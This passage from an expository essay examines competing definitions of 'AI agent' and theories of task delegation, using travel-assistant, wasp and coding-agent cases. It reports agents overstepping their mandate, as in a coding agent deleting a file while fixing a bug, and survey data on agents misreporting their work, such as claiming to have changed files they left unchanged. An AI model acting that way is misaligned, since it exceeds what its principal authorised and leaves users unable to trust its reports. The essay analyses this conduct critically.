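# Defining AI agents by delegated tasks, and the competing definitions of agency

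## Two meanings of "agent", and six cases to test them on

Software companies now use the term "AI agent" for a program that carries out a user's task in a series of steps, using other software along the way. The word "agent" is much older than these programs, and people apply it to AI systems for different reasons. Some call a system an agent because they can hand it tasks. Others use the word for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat, or for anything whose behaviour they can predict by assuming that it has a goal. Many philosophers reserve it for beings with intentions of their own, which clearly excludes a thermostat.

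Definitions of "agent" vary so widely that the OECD published a paper in February 2026, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, comparing the features they cite most often. Some researchers think the word is no longer useful as it stands, as the title *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) shows.

### Acting, and acting for someone else

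Much of the trouble in defining "agent" comes from an ambiguity in ordinary English. Merriam-Webster defines an agent as "one that acts or exerts power", and also as "one who is authorized to act for or in the place of another". The Medieval Latin *agens*, from a verb meaning to drive or to do, already had both meanings. Below, "doer" refers to the first meaning and "representative" to the second.

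A wild wasp hunting caterpillars is a doer but not a representative, because nobody sent it. A gardener may be glad to lose the caterpillars, but the wasp does not catch them for her, and she has no authority to call it off. A company's sales representative is also a doer, but it makes sense to ask whom she acts for, what the company has authorised, and whether a deal she signs binds it. The old *Century Dictionary*, reproduced on Wordnik, has much the same contrast. Insects appear there as "agents of fertilization", while the person on whose behalf someone else acts is "called his principal".

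A principal is the person, organisation or system on whose behalf an agent does a task. The list includes systems because one program can now give work to another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, as the agent's user. Its example is a chatbot that passes a person's question to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge.

Computer scientists noticed the double meaning early. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions, along with a mailing list's FAQ that deliberately gave none. They concluded that the definitions drew on one or both of the common uses. IBM's, for instance, combined them, describing software that carries out operations on behalf of a user or another program with some degree of independence. Franklin and Graesser then reasoned that whoever acts in place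 of another must also act, so they set out to define the doer. The inference is sound, but the resulting definition leaves out the principal, and therefore the question of permission.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law, for the strict legal definition of an agent as a representative. Under that definition, a principal assents to an agent's acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so. Kolt notes that computer scientists define agency differently. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent in computer science is a tool that adds to what people can do, whereas an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality.

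The dictionary also defines an agent as "a means or instrument by which a guiding intelligence achieves a result", a sense close to "tool" that fits awkwardly between the doer and the representative. A pen is an instrument in this sense, but it doesn't represent its owner. A program that books flights could be compared to either the pen or the sales representative. Kolt classifies earlier generative systems, which wrote essays or made pictures on request, as tools, and AI agents as actors. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present".

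### How a current AI agent works

A current AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text from the text it is given. The model cannot open a file or buy a ticket on its own. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies these abilities. Kolt sorts what a scaffold provides into planning, memory and the use of tools. Tools are software through which the system affects something outside itself, for example by fetching a web page or clicking a button.

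Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how the parts of the company's coding agent, Codex, fit together. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains a list of the available tools, some standing instructions, a description of which folders the model may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request.
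2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here it might ask for a command that prints the README.
3. The scaffold runs the command.
4. The scaffold adds the command's output to the prompt and sends the whole of it back to the model, which produces its next step in the light of the result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it, such as a note that the diagram is in place. Control then goes back to the user.

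A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and the most powerful tools let the model run code, so it can do nearly anything a person could do by typing commands into the same machine. The loop can also stop for reasons other than success, for example because the model reaches a length limit or refuses to continue. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* treats the loop as the only difference between a chatbot and an agent: a chatbot returns text, while an agent gets its output back as new input until some condition ends the process.

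In Bolin's account, Codex sends the full history of the conversation with every request, because the service that runs the model does not rely on any record of the previous request. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. So the agent's ability to keep track of what it was doing ten steps ago depends on the scaffold at least as much as on the model. Engineers don't agree on what to call the agent. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same thing. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, says that strictly the agent is the decision-making loop driven by the model, and the harness is the software around it, though he too uses the terms loosely. Neither the model nor the scaffold can fix a bug without the other, so it is simplest to count the two together as the system that acts.

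The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (September 2026) covers 25 organisations in 11 countries. Practitioners interviewed for it reported using agentic systems in software development, cybersecurity, network planning, scientific discovery and public administration. Staff at the AI company Anthropic use agents to write code, make sales and process contracts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

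Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without direction or approval from its principal, and the principal sets much of it. None of the organisations in the OECD interviews gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many had them stop at a checkpoint for a person to review the work. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with intelligence, since even a thermostat can run all winter unsupervised. It also doesn't require a system to choose its own ends. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, while the agents choose sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and the car does the driving.

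### Six cases

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition they collected came directly from the examples its author had in mind. If so, a definition built around coding agents will fit coding agents well, but that fit is little evidence that the definition is right. A fairer test needs cases that no single school of thought would have picked.

- **A thermostat.** It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Franklin and Graesser found that it met every requirement of their own definition, and they let the result stand: "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes."
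- **AlphaGo.** This is the program, built by the company DeepMind, that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It selects moves that make a win more likely, and it can find moves that none of its designers would have thought of. But the designers fixed the goal, and its whole world is a board.
- **A chatbot with no tools.** It answers questions in text and can do nothing else. If its advice leads to a purchase or a resignation, a person has to carry that out. The case tests whether producing words counts as acting, and whether a system with no loop can still do a job for someone.
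- **A travel assistant.** A traveller tells it to rebook a flight and not to exceed a budget. The assistant can search, compare and pay. She has fixed the result and the spending limit, and has left open the airline, the route and the order of the steps.
- **A wasp.** It hunts, builds and defends a nest, and it has no principal. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some title to agency even to the larva of a sponge, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A wasp does a good deal more than that.
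- **A coding agent that oversteps.** A programmer asks it to fix a bug. It fixes the bug, and on the way it does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a file that another program needs.

The coding agent's mistake has an ordinary explanation. Bolin stresses that the output of such a system includes the changes its tool calls make to files as it works, not just its closing message. The deletion may be over before the programmer reads anything. The agent is limited partly by instructions in the prompt and partly by a sandbox, a set of technical restrictions on what a command can reach. In Codex, the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

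The travel assistant and the wasp show the difference between the two meanings most clearly. Someone who thinks of agents as representatives will readily call the assistant an agent and see no reason to call the wasp one. A biologist may well do the opposite, because the wasp keeps itself alive by what it does, while the assistant has nothing at stake in the flight.

### What a definition can be for

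Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook of AI, warned in 1995 that the notion of an agent was a tool for analysing systems and "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents". Chai and Railton also observe that definitions vary with their purpose, and they advise against looking for a canonical one. Four purposes are common, and they require different things of a definition.

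Some people need to sort systems into agents and non-agents. A legislator deciding which programs a rule covers wants a test that two officials would apply with the same result. Franklin and Graesser were also sorting when they asked how agents differ from ordinary programs. Their definition excludes a payroll program because the program runs once and stops, and because its output does not normally affect what it senses later. The definition counts the thermostat as an agent, which looks silly but matters little for their purpose of separating software agents from other software.

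We can predict what a system will do without drawing a line between agents and non-agents. Lee Sedol could not have worked out AlphaGo's next move from its code, but he could safely assume that the move would help it to win. Treating the program as an agent with a goal is a shortcut that is useful when the mechanism is too complicated to trace. The shortcut also works for a thermostat, but it saves almost no effort because the wiring is just as easy to follow.

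Anyone who wants to measure progress needs a definition that allows for degrees of agency. If last year's coding agent and this year's both count as agents, a yes-or-no definition can't distinguish them, even when one can work for ten minutes and the other for a day. People measuring progress will want a quantity that two laboratories can check against each other, and may not care whether the system has intentions.

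The last purpose is to hold someone accountable. After the coding agent deletes the file, the people affected want to know who gave it the task, what that person authorised, and who could have stopped it. Establishing that the system senses and acts on its environment does little to answer those questions. At a symposium on agency held in May 2026 by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, the ethicist Dominic Martin recommended beginning with questions of this sort. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that he advised starting with responsibility, governance or moral status, whichever is at stake, rather than with the abstract question of whether an AI system is truly conscious.

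It is good advice, and it explains why a definition can suit one purpose and not another without being wrong. The risk is that people who classify something as an agent for one purpose will assume it is an agent for other purposes too. Engineers call AI systems agents for technical reasons, but Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at the same symposium, worried that the label causes confusion about responsibility, trust and moral standing.

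Starting from the purpose still leaves the older philosophical questions open. If blame requires intentions, anyone deciding whether to blame the coding agent itself for the lost file has to find out whether it has any. Anandi Hattiangadi, also speaking there, held that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, however closely their behaviour resembles that of beings that have them.

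## What it is to delegate a task

To settle who is responsible for the deleted file, we need to know what the programmer did when she handed over the bug. She delegated a task, and there is more than one account of what that involves. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study cognition at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, gave an early and detailed one in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They observed that one of the main notions of an agent depends on the ideas of a task and of acting on someone's behalf, so it needs a theory of delegation. They also wanted to explain degrees of autonomy by the different ways people delegate.

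### A task as part of someone's plan

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. They keep the two together because delegating one always delegates the other. A traveller who tells someone to buy a ticket wants the ticket for some result. If she asks only to be in Madrid on Tuesday, she also delegates whatever action gets her there, even if she doesn't know what it will be.

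They write Delegates(A B τ) for "A delegates τ to B". Roughly, this means that A needs or would like B to do something and makes B's doing it part of her own plan. Suppose a traveller plans to fly to Madrid on Tuesday, sign a contract at two o'clock and fly home that evening. When the airline cancels her flight, she delegates the rebooking to her travel assistant, which is one step in a plan that is still hers.

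Delegation has a counterpart, which they call adoption. B adopts a task when it takes on a goal because the goal is A's, and keeps that goal only as long as A does. An assistant that has adopted the rebooking should therefore drop it if the traveller calls off the trip.

Both notions are defined by what the parties believe, want and intend. A delegation can exist in one party's mind alone, without any exchange between the parties.

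### Relying on someone who has agreed to nothing

In weak delegation, A takes advantage of something that B will do anyway. She makes no request and has no influence on B. Falcone and Castelfranchi give these conditions:

1. A has the task, meaning the action and its result, as a goal.
2. A believes that some other agent, B, is able to achieve it.
3. A believes that B will achieve it in time. If B is the kind of thing that has intentions, A also believes that B intends to.
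4. A prefers to achieve it through B.
5. A makes achieving it through B her goal.
6. For as long as she has that goal, A also aims not to do the task herself.

The first four make up A's trust in B, which the two authors call the potential for relying on B. The last two make up A's decision to rely on B.

Suppose the assistant watches for cancelled flights and has always rebooked them without being asked. The traveller reads the airline's message at midnight, sends no instruction and goes to sleep. She has weakly delegated the rebooking. Condition 6 introduces the risk. Because she is counting on the assistant, she doesn't look for a seat herself, and if it does nothing she has no flight.

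The conditions also separate relying on something from benefiting from it. A gardener who is pleased that a wasp eats her caterpillars has not delegated anything to it. If she decides not to spray because she is counting on the wasp, she meets all six conditions. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this sort of consequence, since they allow weak delegation to something with no mind.

Strict delegation requires an agreement. A asks or orders B to do a task, and B accepts and adopts it. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the result as a set of mutual beliefs, which each party holds and knows the other holds. These include most of what was already on A's side, namely that she wants the task done, that B can and will do it in time, and that she won't do it herself. With the agreement, B also believes that it can do the task and that A wants it done, intends to do it for A, and is committed to A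 to do it.

Whether anyone can strictly delegate to today's software depends on how literally we read "believes" and "intends". Hattiangadi, who thinks that language models have neither beliefs nor intentions, would have to say that the traveller's assistant cannot enter into such an agreement, even if it says it accepts. The traveller can still weakly delegate to the assistant whether or not it has beliefs or intentions, because every condition for weak delegation describes her own state of mind.

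### How much the principal leaves open

A principal can specify a task in more or less detail. In closed delegation, she specifies it completely and expects B only to carry out elementary actions. "Buy seat 14C on flight 310 with this card" is nearly closed. In open delegation, she gives an abstract action or just a result, such as "Get me to Madrid by two on Tuesday", and B works out the rest.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe delegation that leaves open whether to act at all. The traveller might say, "If it looks as though they'll cancel, move me to another flight." The assistant then has to decide what counts as a likely cancellation. Even if the condition is precise, B may have to plan how to find out whether it holds.

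Anyone who openly delegates a practical action also delegates some thinking. B has to find a plan and apply it, and may have to choose between several. Falcone and Castelfranchi call B's share of these decisions its discretion. If the traveller asks for a result and leaves the means open, she cannot keep all the choices for herself, because B has to choose the means.

Open delegation also helps people who are neither busy nor unskilled, because the delegate may know things they don't. In ten minutes, the assistant will know which seats are free, which the traveller doesn't know now. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, argue that a principal who wants to benefit from a delegate's local knowledge cannot fully specify the task. In their 1999 paper, they go further and argue that delegating to any autonomous agent leaves some openness,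 since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions.

As a result, people and programs can work together on a plan that nobody knows in full, even though someone knows each part. The assistant may never hear about the contract, and the traveller may never learn that it tried four airlines. They can also differ over how open the task was. She may have meant "the same flight, a day later", while the assistant understood "any flight on Tuesday".

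### Who checks the result

Somebody may also need to make sure that the action worked. Assuming for simplicity that one agent does the checking, Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities:

- The delegate checks. The assistant looks for the airline's confirmation and tells the traveller that she has a seat.
- A third party checks. Her company's travel office compares the booking with her calendar.
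- Nobody checks, and she finds out at the airport.
- The principal checks. She opens the airline's app and looks.

The principal may never state which of these she has chosen. Her choice can follow from the parties' roles or their past dealings.

Letting the delegate check its own work saves effort, but the delegate may misreport what it did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user had not expected. They found 6,623 such failures, and in 10.3% of them the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of fifteen files unchanged after saying it had changed them all. The figure doesn't measure how often agents do this, because people tend to post about memorable failures. Users who check the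 work themselves can miss failures too. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures these users considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

These choices determine autonomy in Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory. B is more autonomous the less A specifies, the more decisions she leaves to it, and the more of the checking she gives up or passes to B. A can give B freedom in one of these respects and not in another. For example, the traveller might trust the assistant to find a good flight but insist on approving the payment.

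### When the delegate does more, or something else

The delegate also has choices, which Falcone and Castelfranchi sort into levels of help by comparing the task B takes on with the task A delegated. Showing all the levels requires a more specific request than before, so the traveller now asks for the direct 7:40 flight to Madrid on Tuesday and the evening flight home, for no more than 300 euros.

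| Level of help | What the delegate does | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sub help | Achieves only part of the result | Books the flight out but not the flight home |
| Literal help | Does exactly what the principal delegated | Books both flights |
| Overhelp | Does more, without changing her plan | Books both flights and moves her airport taxi to match |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different action | Notices that the 7:40 often runs late and books the 6:30 |
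| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Books the 6:30 and moves the taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she had overlooked, leaving the task wholly or partly undone | Learns that the other side is willing to sign online, and claims a refund |

The same behaviour can count as a different level of help depending on how open the delegation was. If the traveller had asked only to reach Madrid by two o'clock within her budget, booking the 6:30 would be literal help, since she would not have specified a flight.

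In overhelp and the critical forms of help, B does something other than what A asked, but does it for her benefit. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, a term that excludes simple misunderstandings and cases where B has aims of its own. They think most of these conflicts end quickly because A has usually entitled B to take some initiative, which means both know that she won't object or be surprised. When she does object, it is for one of a few reasons.

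She may have arranged other parts of the plan around the part that B changed. For example, a colleague may have planned to meet her on the 7:40 to read through the contract, or the travel office may have already moved the taxi, so that two are now coming. She may also disagree about what the new action will achieve. Perhaps the assistant expects the 6:30 to get her there in good time, but she knows that no train reaches the airport that early.

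The remaining reason concerns role and status. Even if the 6:30 suits her perfectly, the decision might not be the assistant's to make, for instance because her company lets only a manager approve a change of flight. The objection is then that the assistant has exceeded its mandate, meaning what the principal has authorised it to do and within what limits.

The coding agent that deletes a file while fixing a bug can run into both kinds of trouble. If it deleted the file to tidy up, it was attempting overhelp, and the attempt failed because another program needed the file. But even if the file had been useless, the programmer could reasonably object because she had only asked the agent to fix the bug.

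Of the failures users complained about in Mittal and colleagues' collection, 11.5% were departures from an agreed or expected course of action, 7.5% were work outside the task, and 4.2% were consequential steps taken without asking. Unnecessary requests for permission made up 1.2%. We can't tell from a complaint whether the agent changed course to serve its user better or lost track of what she wanted, so we can't count all of these as collaborative conflicts in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense.

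In a small experiment, people responded unevenly to critical help. Cantucci and Falcone's 2022 paper, *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent*, describes a humanoid robot that chose tours of a virtual museum for 26 people. The robot asked each visitor for a favourite period of art, weighed the answer against what the museum's curators considered important, and picked a different period for 15 of them. Of those 15, seven rated their satisfaction with the recommendation at 4 or 5 out of 5, and four gave it the lowest mark. Someone who had asked for the Baroque and got Caravaggio gave it a 5, while someone who had asked for Cubism and got Expressionism gave it a 1. With so few people these are only anecdotes, but they suggest that critical help works when the delegate has correctly guessed the reason for the request. The robot was also serving the curators, so it was not purely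 helping the visitor.

One response to this risk is to let the delegate act freely only where it can be fairly sure of its mandate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope". The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must either refer the matter upwards or do nothing when an action falls outside it. The agent can often only estimate whether an action falls inside, and it needs to be more certain when the action is more serious. If the assistant is 90% sure that the traveller would accept the 6:30, that might be enough to reserve a seat it can cancel for free, but not to buy a non-refundable one.

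### Handing over authority and responsibility

Falcone and Castelfranchi noted that conflicts over role and status extend beyond their analysis of plans. Such conflicts are central to a more recent account from Google DeepMind, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. This includes clear roles and limits, clarity about what the principal intends, and some way for the parties to establish trust. The paper normally applies the term only to tasks more complex than those a program would give to one of its own subroutines. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory describes what goes on in people's minds, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes how delegation should work, especially between AI agents that have never dealt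 with each other.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution" of a narrow, strictly specified task from "open-ended delegation", in which the delegate may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. This resembles the distinction between closed and open delegation. They add a list of eleven task characteristics, four of them especially important, that help determine how much freedom the delegate should have and how closely anyone should watch it.

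A task is more verifiable when checking its result takes less effort and fewer resources. Verifiability is high for mathematical proofs and code with good tests, and low for open-ended research. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the principal should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting it into smaller tasks until each can be checked. Falcone and Castelfranchi ask who checks a task that has already been chosen, whereas under this rule, whether someone can check the result helps determine which task to delegate. The traveller's rebooking is easy to verify because the airline either has a seat in her name or doesn't.

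Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a task's effects. The assistant can delete a draft email, but it can't take back one it has sent. Two bookings that look the same can differ in reversibility, depending on the fare rules. If a reversible task fails, the system may give it to another delegate. If an irreversible and important one fails, Tomašev and colleagues want the system to stop at once or bring in a person.

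Criticality is how much depends on the task and how bad failure would be. It can differ between otherwise identical tasks. Booking the same flight might be more critical for a passenger going to a funeral than for one going to a sales call. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of taste. Arriving by two o'clock is a matter of fact, but if the traveller had asked for "a pleasant journey", the assistant would have to keep asking her what she meant. Tomašev and colleagues expect subjective tasks to need this kind of repeated feedback from a person.

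For short, predictable tasks where little is at stake, all this checking and negotiating could take more effort than the task is worth, so Tomašev and colleagues would skip the procedure for them.

### Chains of delegation

A delegate can delegate in turn. The traveller (A) asks her assistant (B) for a flight, and the assistant passes the search to a specialist booking agent (C). Castelfranchi and Falcone listed the possibility of sub-delegation among the dimensions of their theory in 1998. Tomašev and colleagues work out how sub-delegation affects checking and permission.

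The traveller has no agreement with the booking agent and may not know that it exists. She can't easily watch it, and the assistant's owner may prefer not to reveal its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore have the assistant check the booking agent's work and send her a signed report on it. She then verifies the assistant's own work and that it properly checked the booking agent's. This works only if she has grounds to trust the assistant's ability to monitor the booking agent.

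Permissions should shrink as a task passes down the chain. The assistant may hold her passport details and her card, but an agent that only searches for flights needs just the dates and the destination. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each delegate pass on only the access the sub-task requires, so that a compromised agent at the end of the chain can't do much damage. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the same requirement to every link in a network of users, agents, tools and supervisors. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) also let the principal set a limit, K, on the length of the chain. If K is 0, the delegate may not pass the task on, and if K is 1, it may do so once. They also trace each agent's access to a resource back along the chain to a human user who is allowed to use it, so nobody can gain a permission just by delegating through intermediaries.

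Meaning can also be lost as a task passes from one agent to the next. Suppose a traveller wants to be at a meeting by two. The assistant asks for "arrival before two", and the booking agent finds a flight that lands at 1:50. Each has obeyed the instruction it received, but the traveller will be late. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that the zone is wide in current AI systems, which comply with any request that doesn't set off a safety filter, and that small errors can therefore pass unchallenged down a long chain. They want agents to notice when an acceptable-looking request is ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask a person. Falcone and Castelfranchi wanted something similar from a critical helper,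 but would also let it act on its own better idea.

Tomašev and colleagues hold that a delegate remains accountable for everything it took on, including work it passes to a subcontractor. For very long delegation chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A court might not assign liability on those terms.

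### Is reliance enough?

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, the gardener delegates to the wasp when she leaves the spray in the shed. Tomašev and colleagues' definition excludes this case because she has given the wasp no authority and it has no obligation to her.

Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, called his broad notion of delegation more basic than the "institutional" notion common in organisations, in which the principal also empowers the delegate and passes on some responsibility or duty. He repeated that the delegate may be unaware of the delegation. From his point of view, the DeepMind researchers use "delegation" to mean only one important kind of delegation.

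Others think his definition is too broad. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, agree that delegation requires reliance but deny that reliance is enough. They argue that delegation is an act of communication, in which A intends to let B know that she is relying on it and that it now has permission to act. A must have the authority to grant that permission, and B must not already have it. In their example, a mechanic has no right to open up a car until the owner asks for a repair. When the delegation is an order, A creates an obligation instead of a permission. Longin and Nguyen criticise Falcone and Castelfranchi for leaving the communication implicit. *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics* (Doherty, Heintz and Landén, 2011) also treats delegation as a speech act, in a system for robots that work with human operators.

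Longin and Nguyen's analysis fits the traveller's payment very well, because the assistant may charge her card only once she tells it to. The analysis fits the search less well. It requires that B previously lacked permission, but anyone may look up fares on a public website, so by this condition she could not delegate comparing them. Yet comparing fares is surely part of what she handed over. The condition seems too strong for a definition of delegation, although it does identify the parts of a task where overstepping is most serious.

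Requiring a transfer of responsibility causes a different difficulty. "Transfer" suggests that the principal no longer has what she passed on, but in Tomašev and colleagues' own chains, B remains answerable to A after giving work to C, so C gains a responsibility without B losing one. If C is a program, someone also has to find a way to hold it accountable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having delegates put down a deposit that they forfeit if they lose a dispute, and keeping records of past performance that affect their future earnings. An ordinary travel assistant has no money to forfeit and no earnings to protect. If a delegate had to be accountable, the traveller would have delegated nothing to the assistant, even though she gave it her card and is depending on it to get her to Madrid.

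The broad notion describes her position better and covers more of the ways people use these systems, but reliance alone doesn't determine what the delegate was allowed to do. The programmer relied on the coding agent to fix a bug, which doesn't show whether it was allowed to delete files along the way. So it is clearer to keep reliance and mandate separate. Below, "delegation" means relying on another to carry out a task within one's own plan, with or without an agreement or a mandate. A wasp can then be a delegate with no mandate, which matters to anyone who hopes to define agents by the tasks people can delegate to them.

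## Agents defined by the tasks people can delegate to them

People who define agents by delegated tasks mean systems that can take over a piece of work and get it done for someone. Under this definition, a wasp isn't an agent just because someone relies on it.

### Versions of the definition

By 1998, Castelfranchi and Falcone already treated "task" and "on behalf of" as the basis of one leading notion of an agent. AI companies now use almost the same words. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, conventional software helps people streamline a workflow, whereas an agent carries out the workflow for them. OpenAI's *Agents*, a page for developers, keeps the definition and adds a language model, tools and guardrails.

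OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* gives managers a different definition. It defines an AI agent by its ability to make plans and decisions and pursue a goal on its own, within limits that people set, but doesn't mention anyone the system acts for. A program that pursued a goal of its own inside a sandbox would therefore meet this definition but not the one for developers. OpenAI probably didn't intend the difference, but it matches the old distinction between an agent as someone who acts and an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf.

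Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, give a fuller definition for AI assistants. They define an assistant as an artificial agent that people can talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. "On a user's behalf" means that the assistant can make and follow its own plans within the user's goals, but shouldn't set goals of its own. Meeting the user's expectations takes more than obeying instructions. If the travel assistant finds a cheap route to Madrid that includes a night bus, it should ask before booking, because the traveller wouldn't expect a night bus.

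Keeling and colleagues define assistants by function, meaning what their designers intend them to do. They point out that we treat human roles the same way. A sales assistant has that job because she is supposed to recommend products, not because she is able to. The functional definition also allows for malfunction. A program that sends an email its user never expected is still an assistant, but one that has gone wrong. It would not count as an assistant if we defined assistants as systems that do tasks as their users expect.

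However, their definition already contains the word "agent", which they explain in terms of perceiving and acting on an environment. They use delegation to distinguish assistants from other agents, not to explain what an agent is.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use delegation to avoid that question. When people want something done, they can delegate responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. Saying that the systems assist the people would describe the same arrangement from the systems' perspective, and Critch and Krueger didn't want their arguments to depend on AI having one. So they "treat humans as the primary seat of agency". Their term "AI system" covers tools, agents, societies of machines and things that are none of these. They ask whether people can understand the system, instruct it and regain control of it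 when instructions fail, rather than what the system is. They say this also keeps attention on the people accountable for it. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, adopted their passage as its entire *Delegation* entry, edited by Remmelt (2020).

Someone could accept everything Critch and Krueger say about delegation and still deny that any AI system is an agent. Defining agents by delegation requires the further step of calling the system that receives the task an agent.

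### Making the definition exact

"Accomplishes tasks on your behalf" leaves out which tasks, how often the system succeeds and how much help it needs. A more exact version has four blanks to fill in:

> A system is an agent relative to a given principal, class of tasks, success rate and amount of supervision. It qualifies if, for tasks in that class, the principal can state the result she wants, leave the system to work out at least some of the steps, and get that result with at least that success rate and no more than that amount of supervision.

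The definition covers only open delegation, in which the principal leaves some of the steps open. It includes the principal because results depend on who is asking. For example, a traveller who knows the fare rules will write better instructions and notice more mistakes than one who doesn't.

The class of tasks matters even more. If the travel assistant gets 95% of simple changes right but only 60% of trips with several stops, its overall success rate depends on the mix of requests. The rate is 91.5% when nine in ten requests are simple and 77.5% when half are. One common way to sort tasks is by how long they take a skilled person, which is the basis for measuring a system's time horizon.

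We also have to decide how far success at one task counts as evidence about another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that people trust each other with whole categories of tasks. Someone who wrote good Python code on one project can probably do so on the next. We would rarely have enough evidence to delegate a task if we required a track record on that exact task, and a new system has no record at all. But if we generalise too freely, we will delegate tasks that the system does badly.

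A definition based on delegated tasks has to specify both the success rate and the amount of supervision, because more supervision can raise the success rate. A travel assistant might succeed 99% of the time when the traveller approves every step and 80% of the time when she doesn't. Almost any program can succeed if its supervisor does enough of the work.

### Able, permitted or wise

"The traveller can delegate the rebooking to her assistant" might mean that the assistant is able to do it, that someone has permitted it to, or that relying on it would be wise. These are not always true together. The assistant may be able to book business class when the traveller's employer forbids it. The same employer may allow it to fill in visa forms, which it usually gets wrong. Even when the assistant is both capable and permitted, the traveller may sensibly book the last flight to a funeral herself.

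The exact definition above is about ability. Permission would be a poor basis for it, because a manager could then turn a system into an agent just by authorizing its use. A definition by function, like Keeling and colleagues', differs from one based on ability, permission or wisdom, since designers can intend a system to do something that it can't do, that nobody has permitted and that would be unwise.

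Whether delegating a task is wise depends on how much time it takes to delegate and how much is lost when the agent fails. Suppose a traveller needs 40 minutes to rebook a flight herself. Telling the assistant what she wants takes 4 minutes, and checking the result takes 6. The assistant fails one time in ten. Her check catches nine in ten of those failures, and she then rebooks the flight herself. If she misses a failure, she loses a ten-hour day, or 600 minutes.

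In general, if *s* is the time to specify the task, *c* the time to check it, *p* the chance of failure, *q* the share of failures that the check catches, *D* the cost of doing the task oneself and *L* the cost of a missed failure, then

expected cost of delegating = *s* + *c* + *p* × (*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × *L*)

Here that is 4 + 6 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 600), or 19.6 minutes. Delegating saves her about 20 minutes on average. Small changes can reverse the answer:

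| Situation | Delegating (minutes) | Doing it herself (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 19.6 | 40 |
| She doesn't check | 64 | 40 |
| Her check catches only half the failures | 42 | 40 |
| A missed failure costs ten times as much | 73.6 | 40 |
| A missed failure costs ten times as much, and she makes the same mistake herself once in 100 bookings | 79 | 100 |

With the check, delegating is worthwhile if the assistant fails less than about 31% of the time, compared with 6% without it. The last row matters because people often compare a delegate with a version of themselves that never makes mistakes. When a mistake would waste a lot of time, even a 1% chance of making it adds an hour to the expected time of doing the job personally.

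If "agent" meant "system it is wise to delegate to", the assistant would not count as an agent when the traveller had an important meeting, even though it is the same program in every row.

### When imperfect alignment is good enough

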